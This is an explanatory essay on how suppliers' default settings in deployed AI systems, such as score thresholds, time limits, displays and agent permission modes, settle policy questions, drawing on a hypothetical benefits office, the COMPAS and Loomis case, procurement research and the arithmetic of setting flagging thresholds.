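# Trade-offs built into deployed AI systems between speed, visibility, automation and human judgement, and who decides them

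## How design choices settle questions of policy

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to sort job applications, look for fraud, read medical scans and answer customers. Each system has settings that determine how long it spends on an answer, what it displays, which steps it completes on its own and when a person has to decide. Many of these settings involve a trade-off, meaning that getting more of one good thing means getting less of another with the resources available. A system that answers faster may check less, and one that refers more cases to staff may keep more people waiting. The company that builds or sells the system (the supplier) often chooses a default for each setting before the sale, and that default applies until somebody changes it. The body that buys the system for its own work (the adopting organisation) may not know there is a setting to change. In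 European Union law, the supplier is the "provider" and the adopting organisation the "deployer".

Some settings are engineering matters that a supplier can safely handle alone, but others determine whom an organisation investigates and which mistakes it prefers to make. Anyone who runs such a system, or has to judge how others run it, needs to be able to tell the two apart.

### Four settings in a benefits office

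A hypothetical benefits office receives 10,000 claims a month, of which 200 contain a serious error, meaning one that would lead the office to pay a substantially wrong amount. Staff don't have time to study every claim closely, so the office has bought a tool that scores each one from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning a serious error is more likely. The reviewers are the employees who see the score and can accept, change or reject it. The affected persons are the people about whom the office uses the tool's output, in this case the claimants.

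When the office installs the tool, its settings are already in place. It scores each claim within three seconds, without the tax authority's records if they have not arrived by then. The reviewer sees the score and a coloured bar, but not the facts that raised the score. The office pays any claim that scores below 70 without anyone opening the file. The system flags claims at or above this threshold for a reviewer, who must decide before any money is paid. Someone at the supplier, not at the office, chose the three seconds, the coloured bar and the threshold of 70, possibly with a different office in mind.

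These four settings concern speed, visibility, automation and human judgement. People use these words loosely, so an office that wants to compare arrangements needs to define each one in terms of things it can count.

Speed is the easiest property to measure. The office can record latency, the time between a request and the system's answer, in seconds. It should separately record the days between a claim's arrival and the decision, because a claimant's file can be scored in three seconds and then wait nine days in a queue.

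Visibility is how much a particular person can find out about what the system did and why, so it may differ between a reviewer, a manager and a claimant. One way to measure it for reviewers is to give them fifty scored claims and count how often they correctly name the facts that raised the score.

Automation is the share of cases that the system completes without a person acting. Here it is the number of claims paid without anyone opening them, divided by 10,000.

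Human judgement is the share of cases that a person considers before the result takes effect, with the power, information and time to reach a different result. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) describes automation bias, in which people approve a computer's recommendation because they lack the time, context or skill to do otherwise, or because following it lightens their own responsibility. An office can therefore have low automation on paper and very little human judgement, as when reviewers open every flagged claim but accept every flag in ten seconds. So the office also needs to record how long reviewers spend on each claim and how often they depart from the score.

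### Real trade-offs and plain waste

Once the office has these measures, it can check whether there is a trade-off between catching more errors and limiting reviewers' hours. Suppose the tool lists 1,000 entries a month for review. Reviewers spend 12 minutes on each, or 200 hours in total, and catch 120 of the 200 serious errors. Suppose also that 200 of the entries are repeats, because the tool lists a claim again whenever the claimant corrects a telephone number. Removing the repeats would free 40 hours, which reviewers could use to look for more errors.

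| Arrangement | Entries reviewed | Minutes per entry | Staff hours a month | Serious errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As delivered | 1,000 | 12 | 200 | 120 |
| Repeats removed | 800 | 12 | 160 | 120 |
| Repeats removed, more time per claim | 800 | 15 | 200 | 140 |

Removing the repeats saves 40 hours and loses nothing. The office could instead spend those 40 hours on longer reviews and catch 20 more errors with the same total effort. Either change improves one measure without worsening the other, so the arrangement as delivered was wasting staff time and did not yet involve a trade-off. Once the repeats are gone, the office faces a trade-off, because catching 20 more errors takes another 40 hours, or two hours each. Further measurement of the tool cannot settle whether catching an error is worth two hours of a reviewer's time.

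The same distinction applies to the statistical model inside the tool. A supplier may tell the office that a score which reviewers can understand would be a less accurate score. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, sets out formally when that is true. Let *H* be the set of all models that the supplier could have produced, and let *L(h)* be the error of a model *h* on the data. Let *H_C* be the smaller set of models that also meet some extra demand, such as being simple enough to explain or having equal error rates for two groups of people. Every member of *H_C* is also a member of *H*, and therefore

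min *L(h)* over *H_C* ≥ min *L(h)* over *H*.

An extra requirement, such as explainability, can never lower the smallest achievable error, but it may not raise it noticeably, because many models often perform almost equally well. If *H_A* is the set of models whose error is within a small margin ε of the best, and *H_C* is the set of models that meet the requirement, then the requirement raises the smallest achievable error by more than ε only if the two sets have no member in common. For example, if the best model misjudges 5.0 percent of claims, an explainable one misjudges 5.1 percent, and the office does not care about differences under 0.2 percentage points, then the office can require an explainable model without losing any accuracy that matters to it.

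Fazelpour adds that a less accurate model does not necessarily lead to less accurate decisions, because the model is only one part of the process. A reviewer who can see why a score is high may notice that the tool has misread a payslip, so an office may decide more accurately with a slightly less accurate tool that explains its scores. Much of the literature treats a loss of accuracy in the model as a loss in the decision; Babic and colleagues, for instance, describe lost accuracy as a consequence of procedural fairness. Fazelpour's conceptual argument removes the presumption that explanation must reduce accuracy, but it does not show whether a particular product could be made easier to explain without losing accuracy. To find that out, somebody has to ask the supplier which alternatives it tried. Fazelpour also grants that looking at the whole process often reveals new conflicts.

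### Buying a system and buying a policy

Where a real trade-off remains, someone has to weigh one good against another, and in government that is a policy decision. Mulligan and Bamberger (2019) argue in *Procurement as Policy* that public agencies often unknowingly buy systems with these decisions already built in.

Their argument starts from the choices built into a machine-learning system. The system derives its own rules from examples, but people first choose its objective, which mistakes are preferable and how much certainty is enough. Once in use, it takes over discretion that officials used to exercise. Yet agencies acquire it under procurement rules, which focus on price, competition and fair treatment of bidders. US federal law exempts contracts and internal management from the general duty to publish proposed rules and invite comment. The supplier's engineers therefore settle the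 policy without any official having to give reasons for it, and in many cases no official could describe it. Zuiderveen Borgesius similarly observes that organisations in general rarely make all the relevant decisions themselves when they start to use AI, because others have already made many of them.

Mulligan and Bamberger identify five design choices that involve policy: what the system optimises, the target variable, the model, the training data, and how staff interact with the system.

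The US food-stamp programme provides an example of optimisation. The Department of Agriculture used a system that searched benefit debit card records for signs of fraud by shops, and it disqualified three Somali markets in Seattle based on the findings. In a letter to one of them, Madina Mini Market, the department cited purchases of several hundred dollars, when the state average for that type of shop was $13.83, according to the Seattle Times' *USDA disqualifies three Somalian markets from accepting federal food stamps* (2002). The department also cited large purchases made minutes apart and totals in even dollars. Each pattern had a possible innocent explanation. East African women often shopped in groups of two or three. Families without cars made few trips and bought a lot each time, sometimes a whole goat for as much as $150, to freeze and eat over weeks. Customers also ordered meat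 by the dollar instead of by the pound.

This explanation does not clear the shops, since a $150 goat does not by itself account for a bill of several hundred dollars, and a custom that explains a pattern does not rule out fraud. But it weakens the inference from the pattern to fraud. A single model for all cardholders rests on the assumption that fraud looks the same everywhere, and a small community with different habits has little effect on the average. The department denied targeting an ethnic group, and Mulligan and Bamberger's argument does not require showing that it did. They argue that someone chose between one model for everybody and separate models for groups with different habits, and that this was a choice about whose ordinary shopping would look suspicious. The people affected had much at stake. An advocate told the Seattle Times that some women could not buy halal meat in a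 supermarket because they spoke no English.

The target variable is the quantity that a system learns to predict. Designers often cannot observe what they care about, so they choose a substitute they can measure. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of a company that wants software to find good employees and must first decide whether a good employee is one who sells the most or one who is never late. If poorer people live further from work and their buses run late, choosing punctuality puts them at a disadvantage even if they do the job well.

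Criminal courts want to know whether a person will commit another crime, but nobody has a record of all crimes, so designers train risk tools to predict re-arrest as a stand-in. Arrest data omit offences the police missed and reflect where the police looked. Mulligan and Bamberger cite research which found that Black people in the United States are more likely than white people to be arrested for the same behaviour. A tool that predicts arrests well will reproduce that difference.

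Their main example is COMPAS, a risk assessment tool from the company Northpointe. A 2007 review for California's prison department found little evidence that COMPAS measured what it was supposed to measure. But the Wisconsin Supreme Court, surveying the same research in 2016, noted that a 2010 California study called COMPAS reliable. In that study, the scale for general reoffending reached the conventional standard of .70, though the scale for violence did not. A good result like this answers the objection about re-arrest only if the researchers checked the predictions against something other than arrests.

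Choosing a model also means adopting a theory of how the world works. PredPol, a product that dozens of US police departments adopted, uses mathematics from the study of earthquakes. It divides crimes into background events and aftershocks, with aftershocks becoming rarer with time and distance from the original event. This pattern holds for earthquakes, but applying it to crime assumes that crimes trigger others nearby, and that burglaries and assaults do so in the same way. A police department would probably want to discuss those assumptions if someone stated them plainly.

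Training data are the examples from which a system learns. The California data on COMPAS left out eight groups of inmates with potentially greater needs, including people with mental health classifications, and relied heavily on what offenders said about themselves. The benefits office has a similar problem if its tool learned from errors that past auditors found, because the tool would have learned little about errors in the kinds of claim that auditors seldom opened.

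Default settings and rules for staff can settle questions of policy. Amazon sold its face-matching product Rekognition with a default confidence threshold of 80 percent. Researchers at the American Civil Liberties Union tested it at that setting and found that it wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with people in a database of arrestees. Amazon's own documentation recommended 99 percent or more for many police uses. The two thresholds reflected different judgements about how many false matches to accept to avoid missing a suspect, and the default applied to anyone who did not change it. Rules for staff can have a similar effect. If a judge has to justify on the record any departure from a risk score, agreeing with the score is quicker and safer for the judge's reputation.

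### The use of gender in COMPAS

Mulligan and Bamberger open their article with a case in which Wisconsin's highest court could not find out what policy was built into software the state had bought. A judge had sentenced Eric Loomis after reading a report that included his scores from the software, COMPAS. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process, partly because the scores took gender into account. Northpointe, the developer, considered its method a trade secret and did not disclose how it weighed the factors.

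The two sides disagreed about how COMPAS used gender. Loomis argued that it treated being male as a risk factor. The state's lawyers answered that everyone took the same assessment and that the program then compared each person with a reference group of the same gender. These are very different policies, even for a man and a woman who give identical answers. The man scores higher if the program adds points for being male, but he may well score lower if it ranks each person among their own gender, because men reoffend more on average and his answers look less unusual among men. In a separate opinion in the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Abrahamson wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS works, and that "Few answers were available."

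The majority of the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis without settling the point. It held that a tool that ignored gender would misclassify both men and women, so using gender "promotes accuracy", and that Loomis had not shown that the sentencing judge relied on gender. The judge had said that he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores. But the court limited the use of COMPAS. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and each report must carry warnings for judges, including that the method is secret and that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population.

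Mulligan and Bamberger object that accuracy is not a sufficient reason in law for treating men and women differently. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976) the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that set a higher age for men than for women to buy weak beer, although the state had statistics to support it. Loomis had brought no equal-protection claim, so the Wisconsin judges did not have to address that argument. Mulligan and Bamberger's central complaint, about who made the choice, would stand even if the majority is right that some use of gender is fairer than none. They searched the court record and other sources for evidence that Wisconsin had ever deliberated about gender in the tool, and found none. This does not prove that no discussion took place, but a state that had made the decision should have been able to tell its own supreme court what it was.

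### Telling policy from technical detail

Holding a public debate on every parameter in a piece of software would be absurd, and agencies have defended themselves on roughly that ground. The US Internal Revenue Service described its predictive modelling as "internal enforcement policy", for which it needed no public feedback during development. Mulligan and Bamberger partly agree, accepting that systems that monitor network security or manage supplies are mostly housekeeping. To distinguish these from systems that set policy, they turn to older disputes in which American courts had to decide whether an agency had made a rule or merely organised its own work.

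They draw a test from those cases. A design choice is policy if it limits the later discretion of the agency or its staff in matters with legal consequences for people. The case for treating it as policy is stronger if choosing between possible methods requires a value judgement that neither the statute nor technical knowledge dictates.

In *Pickus v. United States Board of Parole* (1974), the Board had issued a table that gave a range of months in prison for each combination of six classes of offence and four classes of score. The Board called the table a general statement of policy, but the appeals court ruled that it should have let the public comment first. Calculating the score was mechanical and the range of months was narrow, so the table largely determined how long people stayed in prison. In *Hoctor v. U.S. Department of Agriculture* (1996), a regulation required suitable fences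 around dangerous animals, and an internal memorandum set the height at eight feet. Judge Posner reasoned that the more specific the number, the harder it is to claim that it was in the law all along. The cut-off between medium and high risk and Rekognition's 80 percent threshold are both numbers of this kind.

None of these judgments dealt with machine learning, and Mulligan and Bamberger extend the doctrine to it themselves. The doctrine concerns US public agencies, not private firms, although a bank or a hospital can ask itself the same questions. A harder problem is that discretion comes in degrees, since almost any display will sway a reviewer a little. The courts asked whether staff remain free in practice, and an organisation can check that by measuring how often they overrule the tool. Wisconsin's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with a tool like COMPAS in about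 10 percent of cases. If reviewers may overrule a score but do so only once in a thousand cases, either the score is nearly perfect or the reviewers are no longer exercising judgement.

In the benefits office, the threshold of 70 is plainly policy by this test. It rules out a reviewer's judgement for every claim below it and determines which claimants wait for their money. The coloured bar is a less clear case. If reviewers reject red claims more often than amber ones with the same facts, whoever chose the colours has influenced payments. The three-second limit is also policy in this office, though it looks like the most technical setting, because the tool goes ahead without the tax records when they arrive late. The limit therefore determines what evidence counts in a person's claim. If the supplier fetched the records overnight, before anyone asked for a score, the same limit would exclude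 no evidence and could again be left to engineers.

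## Finding out what the supplier has already decided

An office that has just bought a tool to score claims would probably not know that the tool stops waiting for tax records after three seconds. Public bodies have often known much less about software they were already using. For *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018), the legal scholars Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman made open-records requests about six algorithmic programs that 42 agencies in 23 US states were using. Only Allegheny County in Pennsylvania could supply both its algorithms, including the weight of every factor, and substantial detail about how the developers had built them. Mulligan and Bamberger recount that most of the agencies had no record of what problem the software should solve or how to measure its success.

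A public body that replies poorly to a records request may still know how its tool works. Only one of sixteen courts provided any information about a risk assessment tool, and most claimed to be exempt. But in most instances the agencies' own documents showed they had no access to the algorithm, its design or the process for adjusting it.

### Why buyers do not see the choices

*Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025) shows how buyers end up in this position. The researchers interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024, most of them from IT or innovation departments. They asked each employee to walk through a purchase involving AI, and compared the answers with the cities' purchasing handbooks, AI policies and contract templates where they could get them. Five of the seven cities had no capacity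 to develop AI themselves, so they depended on what suppliers sold and were willing to explain. The interviews point to several causes of the buyers' ignorance, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

Suppliers often cited intellectual property when they declined to answer. Interviewees said suppliers had refused to disclose whether the training data contained copyrighted material, whether the supplier would train its models on the city's data, or how accurate the system was for different demographic groups, with two or three interviewees reporting each refusal. A company may have good commercial reasons to hide how it built a model, but trade secrecy is a weaker excuse for not saying whether it will reuse a customer's data, which is a term of the sale.

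Other buyers got answers they could not use. A privacy specialist described asking suppliers for their R-squared value, a measure of how closely a model's predictions fit the data, and having no idea whether the number was good. More disclosure would not have helped the specialist, who needed a colleague able to interpret the number. Suppliers also tended not to volunteer information about a system's risks. Another interviewee's team bought a chatbot without ever discussing with the supplier that it might give people false information.

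Purchasing rules add to the problem because cities buy AI through the same process they use for pencils and school buses. In one city, a committee scored proposals on criteria such as the project plan and the qualifications of the supplier's team. IT staff typically checked whether software was secure, easy to use and compatible with existing systems. These checks are based on the assumption that software does what its programmers specified, so they don't cover whether a model that works on one city's records will work on another's. Cities also had to sign contracts before they could use systems behind suppliers' paywalls, and several employees regretted the terms once they saw the harm the systems caused.

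Some buyers never negotiate terms. A city can "piggyback" on a contract that another government has made with the supplier, often without renegotiating it. The Federation of American Scientists reports that more than four in five state AI contracts in a dataset from the privacy group EPIC went through ValuePoint, a cooperative purchasing programme of the National Association of State Procurement Officials. Joint purchasing saves every participant time, but if the lead negotiator did not ask about a default setting, dozens of governments may end up with it.

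Free and cheap tools can escape review altogether. Cities let employees make purchases below a certain price at their own discretion, and a procurement director explained that these thresholds exist to direct attention to the riskiest projects. They work reasonably well for furniture, but the price of an AI tool is a poor guide to how it can affect the people whose data it handles. An IT leader in one city said that departments could buy such tools without his office finding out until afterwards, whereas another city sent even donated products through a central review. *Want Accountable AI in Government?* (Johnson, Silva and Heidari, 2025) describes how police in New Orleans used predictive software donated by Palantir. Because the software was a donation, the deal did not trigger the usual checks, and key officials and council members did not know about it. The public found out in 2018.

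Suppliers can also add AI features to a tool under an existing contract, after the tool has been properly reviewed. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker. Other cities could not do without their office software and struggled to disable its AI features.

Sometimes the supplier does not know the answer either. For *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people from companies that sell AI to US governments and ten public employees. Many suppliers build their products on another company's large general model, and they often have no information about its training data, licences or internal workings. For instance, if the benefits office's supplier rents a model to read scanned payslips, the supplier may not know which kinds of payslip the model was trained on. The office would then have to ask a company with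 which it has no contract.

Defaults are hard to notice even when nobody is hiding anything. A scoring tool that arrives with its threshold set to 70 can run from the first day, so nothing prompts the office to discuss the number. If the threshold were blank, somebody in the office would have to choose one before the tool could run, and staff would probably meet to discuss it. Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that the effects of some early decisions become apparent only once a system is in use. By then, staff may regard the setting as simply how the product works.

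### Employers who misread their own tools

Private employers in the United Kingdom seem to have misunderstood whether their systems were making decisions. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, gathered evidence about automated recruitment from over 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. According to the law firm Browne Jacobson's *Algorithms in the hiring room*, most employers believed that their tools only supported decisions, when the decisions were solely automated.

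SCL, an association of technology lawyers, words the finding more cautiously in its summary, *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment*, which says that many employers who automate recruitment are "likely" to be relying on decisions without meaningful human involvement. This wording fits the evidence better, because the ICO's *Recruitment rewired* describes the regulator's work with the employers as voluntary engagement, not an audit. Employers who volunteer may be more careful or more worried than average, so the findings do not establish how common the mistake is.

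Suppose a company's software rejects every applicant who scores below 50, and recruiters read the remaining applications with care. The recruiters believe that they make the decisions, but they decide only on the applicants they see, and nobody in the company sees the ones the software rejected. Likewise, nobody at the benefits office sees the 9,200 claims a month that score below 70.

Evidence from elsewhere is thinner. Johnson and colleagues cite earlier research on purchasing staff in Kenya and Uganda and in the US federal government. That research found problems such as gaps in staff's understanding of AI risks and a lack of clear standards.

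### What happens when buyers ask

In the seven US cities, asking suppliers better questions helped only if somebody could act on the answers. One city required an AI review before any purchase. When a supplier told an IT director there that basic information about its model's performance was "proprietary", she turned the product down, as city policy allowed. In other cities, the employees who ran the AI reviews had no power over the final decision, and many purchases went ahead even though the supplier had not met the city's standards.

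Some suppliers were forthcoming. One told a city about the limitations of the autonomous drones it sold, and the city changed its policy to keep the drones out of environments where they were inaccurate. The supplier did not lose the sale, and the city could use the drones more safely. But interviewees told many more stories of suppliers refusing to share information.

These stories may not represent American cities well. The researchers found participants through personal contacts, which tilted the sample towards large cities, and they interviewed no suppliers or residents. They conclude that governments get most AI tools outside formal competitive bidding, but they base this on interviews, not a count of purchases. Cities were only beginning to set up AI reviews at the time, so some have probably improved since. The paper's account of why tools bypass bidding is more reliable than its claim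 about how many do, because a purchase by payment card bypasses bidding however many cities allow it.

### The AI FactSheet as a working form

Several of these cities used questions from the AI FactSheet, a standard form that came out of the same frustration. According to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*, suppliers were hesitant to give staff at the city and other agencies information about privacy and data use. About 50 agencies met in November 2023 to form the GovAI Coalition, which published the form in March 2024. By August 2025 the coalition had over 850 member agencies.

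Several questions in the GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* directly concern hidden choices. Suppliers must describe "all configuration options and default settings" for configurable features. They must also explain under what conditions the system performs poorly, what errors it can make, whether customers can stay on an old model when a new one comes out, and whether a person can overwrite the system's outputs.

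But the request for default settings is the last sentence in a field headed "Purpose", where a supplier can easily miss it. The form also has no direct question about thresholds, response times, the contents of logs or who may change a setting. An honest supplier could therefore complete it and still tell the benefits office little about what has already been decided.

Suppose the office's supplier lists the threshold of 70 as a configurable option. It omits the three-second limit, because its engineers regard the limit as part of the product and no customer has ever changed it. The supplier writes under "Explanation" that reviewers see a score and a colour code, and answers yes to the question about overwriting outputs, since reviewers can overrule any flag. These answers are all true, but the office still would not know that the tool sometimes scores claims without tax records, that reviewers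 cannot see which facts raised a score, or that most claims never reach a reviewer who could overrule the tool.

Real answers are often less complete than that. Kuehnert and colleagues examined 39 forms that suppliers had submitted by October 2025. Two reviewers scored them on a three-point scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group. Suppliers did best at describing what their product was for, with 16 forms earning the top score. On training data, 22 forms earned the lowest score. Performance results were missing from 21 forms, 18 of which referred to some measure of performance without giving a number. None of the suppliers that reported results had tested on publicly available data, so a buyer could not easily compare two products.

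The forms that Kuehnert and colleagues studied were voluntary, and competitors and the public could read many of them. An earlier version, the GovAI Coalition's *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*, carried a notice that the coalition might publish the answers. The scores therefore measure what suppliers are willing to write in such a document, and a serious customer may learn more in private. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using the form to start a conversation and combining it with pilots, system tests or independent audits. One public employee told them that a supplier had answered openly because it did not expect the agency to use the answers against it. Staff leave and memories differ, so the buyer should write down what it learned in these conversations and ask the supplier to confirm it.

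### Questions that draw out the settings

A buyer can find many settings by following one case from arrival to outcome with someone from the supplier who knows the product in detail. At each step, the buyer asks what happens if information is missing, if two records conflict, and if nobody acts. In the benefits office, asking about missing information would reveal the three-second limit, even if neither side had thought of it as a choice. Asking what happens if nobody acts would reveal the automatic payments.

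The written questions below cover the same points and give the buyer a record to keep. The quoted words in the last column come from FactSheets that Kuehnert and colleagues analysed, and the other answers are invented.

| What the buyer needs to know | Question for the supplier | Document that should contain the answer | Answer that is too vague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | At what score does the system flag, block or approve a case? Who chose that number, and using which cases? | Configuration guide, test report | The threshold suits most customers. |
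| Time limit | How long does the system wait for data, and what does it do when they are late? | Technical specification | Results arrive almost instantly. |
| Display | What does the reviewer see? What information does the system hold but not show? | User manual, screenshots from a reviewer's account | The interface is intuitive. |
| Unaided steps | Which results take effect if nobody acts? | Diagram of the whole process | Staff remain in control. |
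| Human review | Which cases does a person open, and can that person change the result? | Process diagram, list of user permissions | There is a "mandatory human review process". |
| Learning | What does the system predict, and from whose records did it learn? | Model documentation | The data were "collected with proprietary methods". |
| Performance | On which cases did you test it? How many errors did it miss, and how many sound cases did it flag? | Test report | "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" |
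| Updates | What can change without our agreement, and how much notice do we get? | Release notes, contract | Updates occur "frequently". |
| Other suppliers | Which parts come from other companies, and which settings do those companies control? | List of components and subcontractors | We use leading models. |
| Logs | What does the system record about each case, for how long, and who can read it? | Logging guide, retention schedule | We keep full audit trails. |
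| Authority | Who can change each setting: you, our administrator or any user? | Table of roles and permissions | Everything is configurable. |

An answer is precise enough if the buyer can use it to predict what the system will do with a particular case. "Everything is configurable" fails this test because it omits the current settings. For every setting, the buyer should get the current value, the available range and the reason for the default. If the reason is that an engineer picked a round number years ago, there is little reason to keep it.

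Claims about accuracy deserve particular suspicion. Kuehnert and colleagues treat an evaluation as a measure combined with a set of data, and a buyer needs to know both to interpret the result. A percentage alone is of little use. In the benefits office, a tool that flagged 180 of the 200 serious errors, along with 980 sound claims, would misjudge 1,000 of the 10,000 claims and so be 90 percent accurate. A tool that flagged only 20 of the errors, along with 820 sound claims, would also misjudge 1,000 claims, so its accuracy would be the same. If the office used neither tool and flagged nothing, it would be right about 9,800 claims, or 98 percent.

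Suppliers also answer a different question from the one the buyer meant. When asked about performance, one reported that the time needed to write a report fell by 70 to 90 percent. That could well matter to a buyer, but the figure doesn't measure whether the reports are accurate.

### Assistants and agents bought by subscription

Organisations often buy general-purpose AI assistants by subscription, without an installation project that would give them an obvious time to ask questions. Many of these products offer several models that differ in speed and cost, and some have an effort setting, which controls how much computation the model uses before it answers. The buyer needs to know which model and effort level employees get by default. It should also ask whether the product ever switches models automatically, for example when demand is high, and whether employees can tell.

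The supplier's choices matter more if the product includes an AI agent, a system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running commands or editing files. Agents commonly have a permission mode that determines which actions they may take without a person's approval. An organisation should find out which mode applies by default, whether an administrator can lock it for everyone, and whether an individual employee can loosen it. It should also ask exactly what the product logs. This may be the text of every request, a list of the agent's actions, or only sign-in times, which would not be enough to reconstruct a mistake.

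The answers should be in the product documentation and the administrator's settings, but somebody should also check them from an ordinary employee's account, because users may be able to override the administrator's choices and a recent update may have switched on a new feature. The organisation should ask whether it can decline such features. In the study of US cities, two interviewees said suppliers had refused to let them opt out of new AI features, and three said the same about the use of their data for training.

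### The supplier's reasons for saying little

Suppliers have reasons to be cautious about disclosure besides wanting to hide a weak product. The companies that Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed worried that competitors could use a public-records request to get anything they wrote to a government. One said it would not want to put its methods on the form because they were its edge over competitors. Small firms had the most to fear because they seldom have lawyers to work out what they can safely disclose.

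A detailed description of a system's components can also help an attacker, and knowing its rules can help people game it. If claimants knew that the benefits office pays claims scoring below 70 without anyone reading them, and knew which facts raise a score, some could adjust a false claim to stay under the threshold.

Answering each buyer's questionnaire separately also costs money. If a proper answer takes two working days and 100 prospective customers each send their own questionnaire, the supplier needs 200 days, or most of one employee's year. A shared form reduces that cost, but if anyone can read the answers, including competitors, the supplier will reveal as little as it can. To keep costs low and still get frank answers, buyers can use a public form for the general description and a confidential annex for the settings. A public body should first check whether the records law that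 applies to it would let it keep the annex confidential.

None of these arguments justifies keeping the settings from the organisation that operates the system. The office can learn that the threshold is 70 and the time limit is three seconds without learning how the supplier built its model. The risk that people will game the threshold is a reason not to publish it, but the supplier can still tell the office, which has little reason to game its own tool. A supplier that fears putting a method in writing can often show the setting on a screen.

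### Buying without leverage

If a large supplier doesn't answer a small organisation's questions, the organisation can still read the supplier's published manuals, which sometimes recommend a setting different from the default, as Amazon's did for Rekognition. Above all, it can test the system on its own cases. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026), the ICO wants employers to run trials and monitor outcomes, as well as question suppliers about their tests for bias.

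The benefits office would start with past claims whose correct outcome it knows. A random sample would give a poor estimate of how many errors the tool catches, because only 2 percent of claims contain a serious error, and 500 random claims would include about 10 such errors. If the tool flagged 8 of those 10, its true detection rate could plausibly be between 49 and 94 percent. If it flagged 80 of 100 known errors, the range would narrow to between 71 and 87 percent. The office should therefore collect claims with known errors, and separately test several hundred sound claims to see how many the tool flags wrongly.

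The known errors won't include the kinds that past auditors missed, so staff also have to pick some claims at random and examine them thoroughly, whatever the tool's score.

The office can also use test claims to discover undisclosed settings. It can submit the same claim with and without tax records, or change only the claimant's postcode, and see whether the score changes. If an identical claim gets a different score a month later, the supplier has probably changed something, or the tool scores the same claim inconsistently. Submitting the claim several times on the same day would help show which.

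If the supplier allows no trial before the sale, the office can sign a short initial contract and run the tool in the background for a month or two. Staff decide claims as before, without seeing the tool's scores, and the office then compares the scores with their decisions. This takes staff time, and no claim gets paid faster in the meantime, but it prevents settings the office does not yet understand from affecting claimants.

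Some of the cities did this kind of work after deployment. The supplier of a gunshot detection system gave one city neither performance results nor advice on how to assess the product, so employees there devised their own measures. An employee in another city welcomed independent testing as a safeguard against selective reporting. Seven of the 19 interviewees thought monitoring and audits should be the supplier's job. This could save money, since a supplier could test once for all its customers, whereas each city has to pay for its own test. But a supplier has little incentive to report bad results, and it does not have the city's cases to test on.

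Buyers can reduce the work of testing by sharing what they find. Kuehnert and colleagues suggest that governments exchange their experiences of products through peer networks, which would let a small office use a larger one's test results. Those results would apply only in part, because the larger office may have different claimants or have changed the threshold.

Test scores alone will not show whether the supplier keeps copies of the office's claims or trains other products on them, and a few hundred cases are too few to reveal rare failures. If the supplier will not answer questions about data, the office can remove names and other details that the tool does not need, or decide not to send it real claims. If the office cannot find out what the tool does when records are missing, it can give incomplete claims to staff instead. The law also requires some suppliers to answer certain questions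 from buyers, and an office with no bargaining power should find out which questions before it accepts a refusal.

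## Setting the threshold between missed cases and false alarms

Once the benefits office knows that its tool flags claims at 70, it has to decide whether that threshold is right. A missed case is an incorrect claim that the tool doesn't flag, and a false alarm is a correct claim that it does. Changing the threshold to reduce one kind of mistake usually increases the other, so whoever sets it decides which mistakes the office will make.

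### From a score to an action

The tool's model combines the facts of a claim, such as declared income and payslips, into a score, and the software compares that score with the threshold to decide whether to flag the claim. Flagged claims wait for a reviewer, and the rest go straight to payment. The office can change what happens to flagged claims without changing the model, for instance by paying them at once and checking them afterwards.

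The scores of erroneous and sound claims overlap, so the office cannot set a threshold that avoids all mistakes. An honest claim from someone with three part-time jobs may score 80, while a false claim with tidy paperwork scores 40. Lowering the threshold adds claims to the flagged group and removes none, so missed cases can only fall and false alarms can only rise. Raising it does the reverse.

Suppose the office tries three thresholds on a month's 10,000 claims, having established by thorough checks which 200 contain serious errors.

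| Threshold | Claims flagged | Errors among them | False alarms | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 300 | 110 | 190 | 90 |
| 70 | 800 | 150 | 650 | 50 |
| 65 | 1,000 | 160 | 840 | 40 |

At a threshold of 65, the tool flags 80 percent of the errors (its sensitivity), but only 16 percent of its flags are right (its precision). At 85, sensitivity drops to 55 percent and precision rises to 37 percent. These figures cover only the tool's flags, and reviewers will overlook some of the flagged errors, depending partly on how much time they have for each claim.

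### The price of one more error caught

Lowering the threshold from 85 to 65 finds 50 more errors but raises 650 more false alarms, or 13 for each extra error found. An office that prefers 65 to 85 is treating a missed case as at least 13 times as bad as a false alarm. If it thought a missed case was only ten times as bad, it would accept at most 500 more false alarms to find those 50 errors.

Comparing only the highest and lowest thresholds can mislead, because the trade-off changes between them. Lowering the threshold from 85 to 70 adds 11.5 false alarms for each extra error caught, but lowering it from 70 to 65 adds 19. An office that considers a missed case 15 times as bad as a false alarm should therefore set the threshold at 70, even though it would prefer 65 to 85.

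The same reasoning gives a rule for a single claim. Let *p* be the probability that the claim contains a serious error, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a missed case. If the office flags the claim, it risks a false alarm, with an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*. If it pays without a check, it risks a missed case, with an expected cost of *pM*. Flagging is at least as good when

(1 − *p*)*F* ≤ *pM*.

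Adding *pF* to both sides gives *F* ≤ *p*(*F* + *M*), and therefore

*p* ≥ *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a missed case is 13 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1/14, or about 7 percent. This matches the comparison between thresholds of 65 and 85. The 700 claims that score from 65 to 84 include 50 errors, or one in 14, so flagging the whole group just breaks even.

With a cut-off as low as 7 percent, the office would stop claims that are very probably sound, because the rule depends on how much harm each mistake would do as well as on which is more likely. The same arithmetic applies to an automatic check that blocks risky commands from an AI agent.

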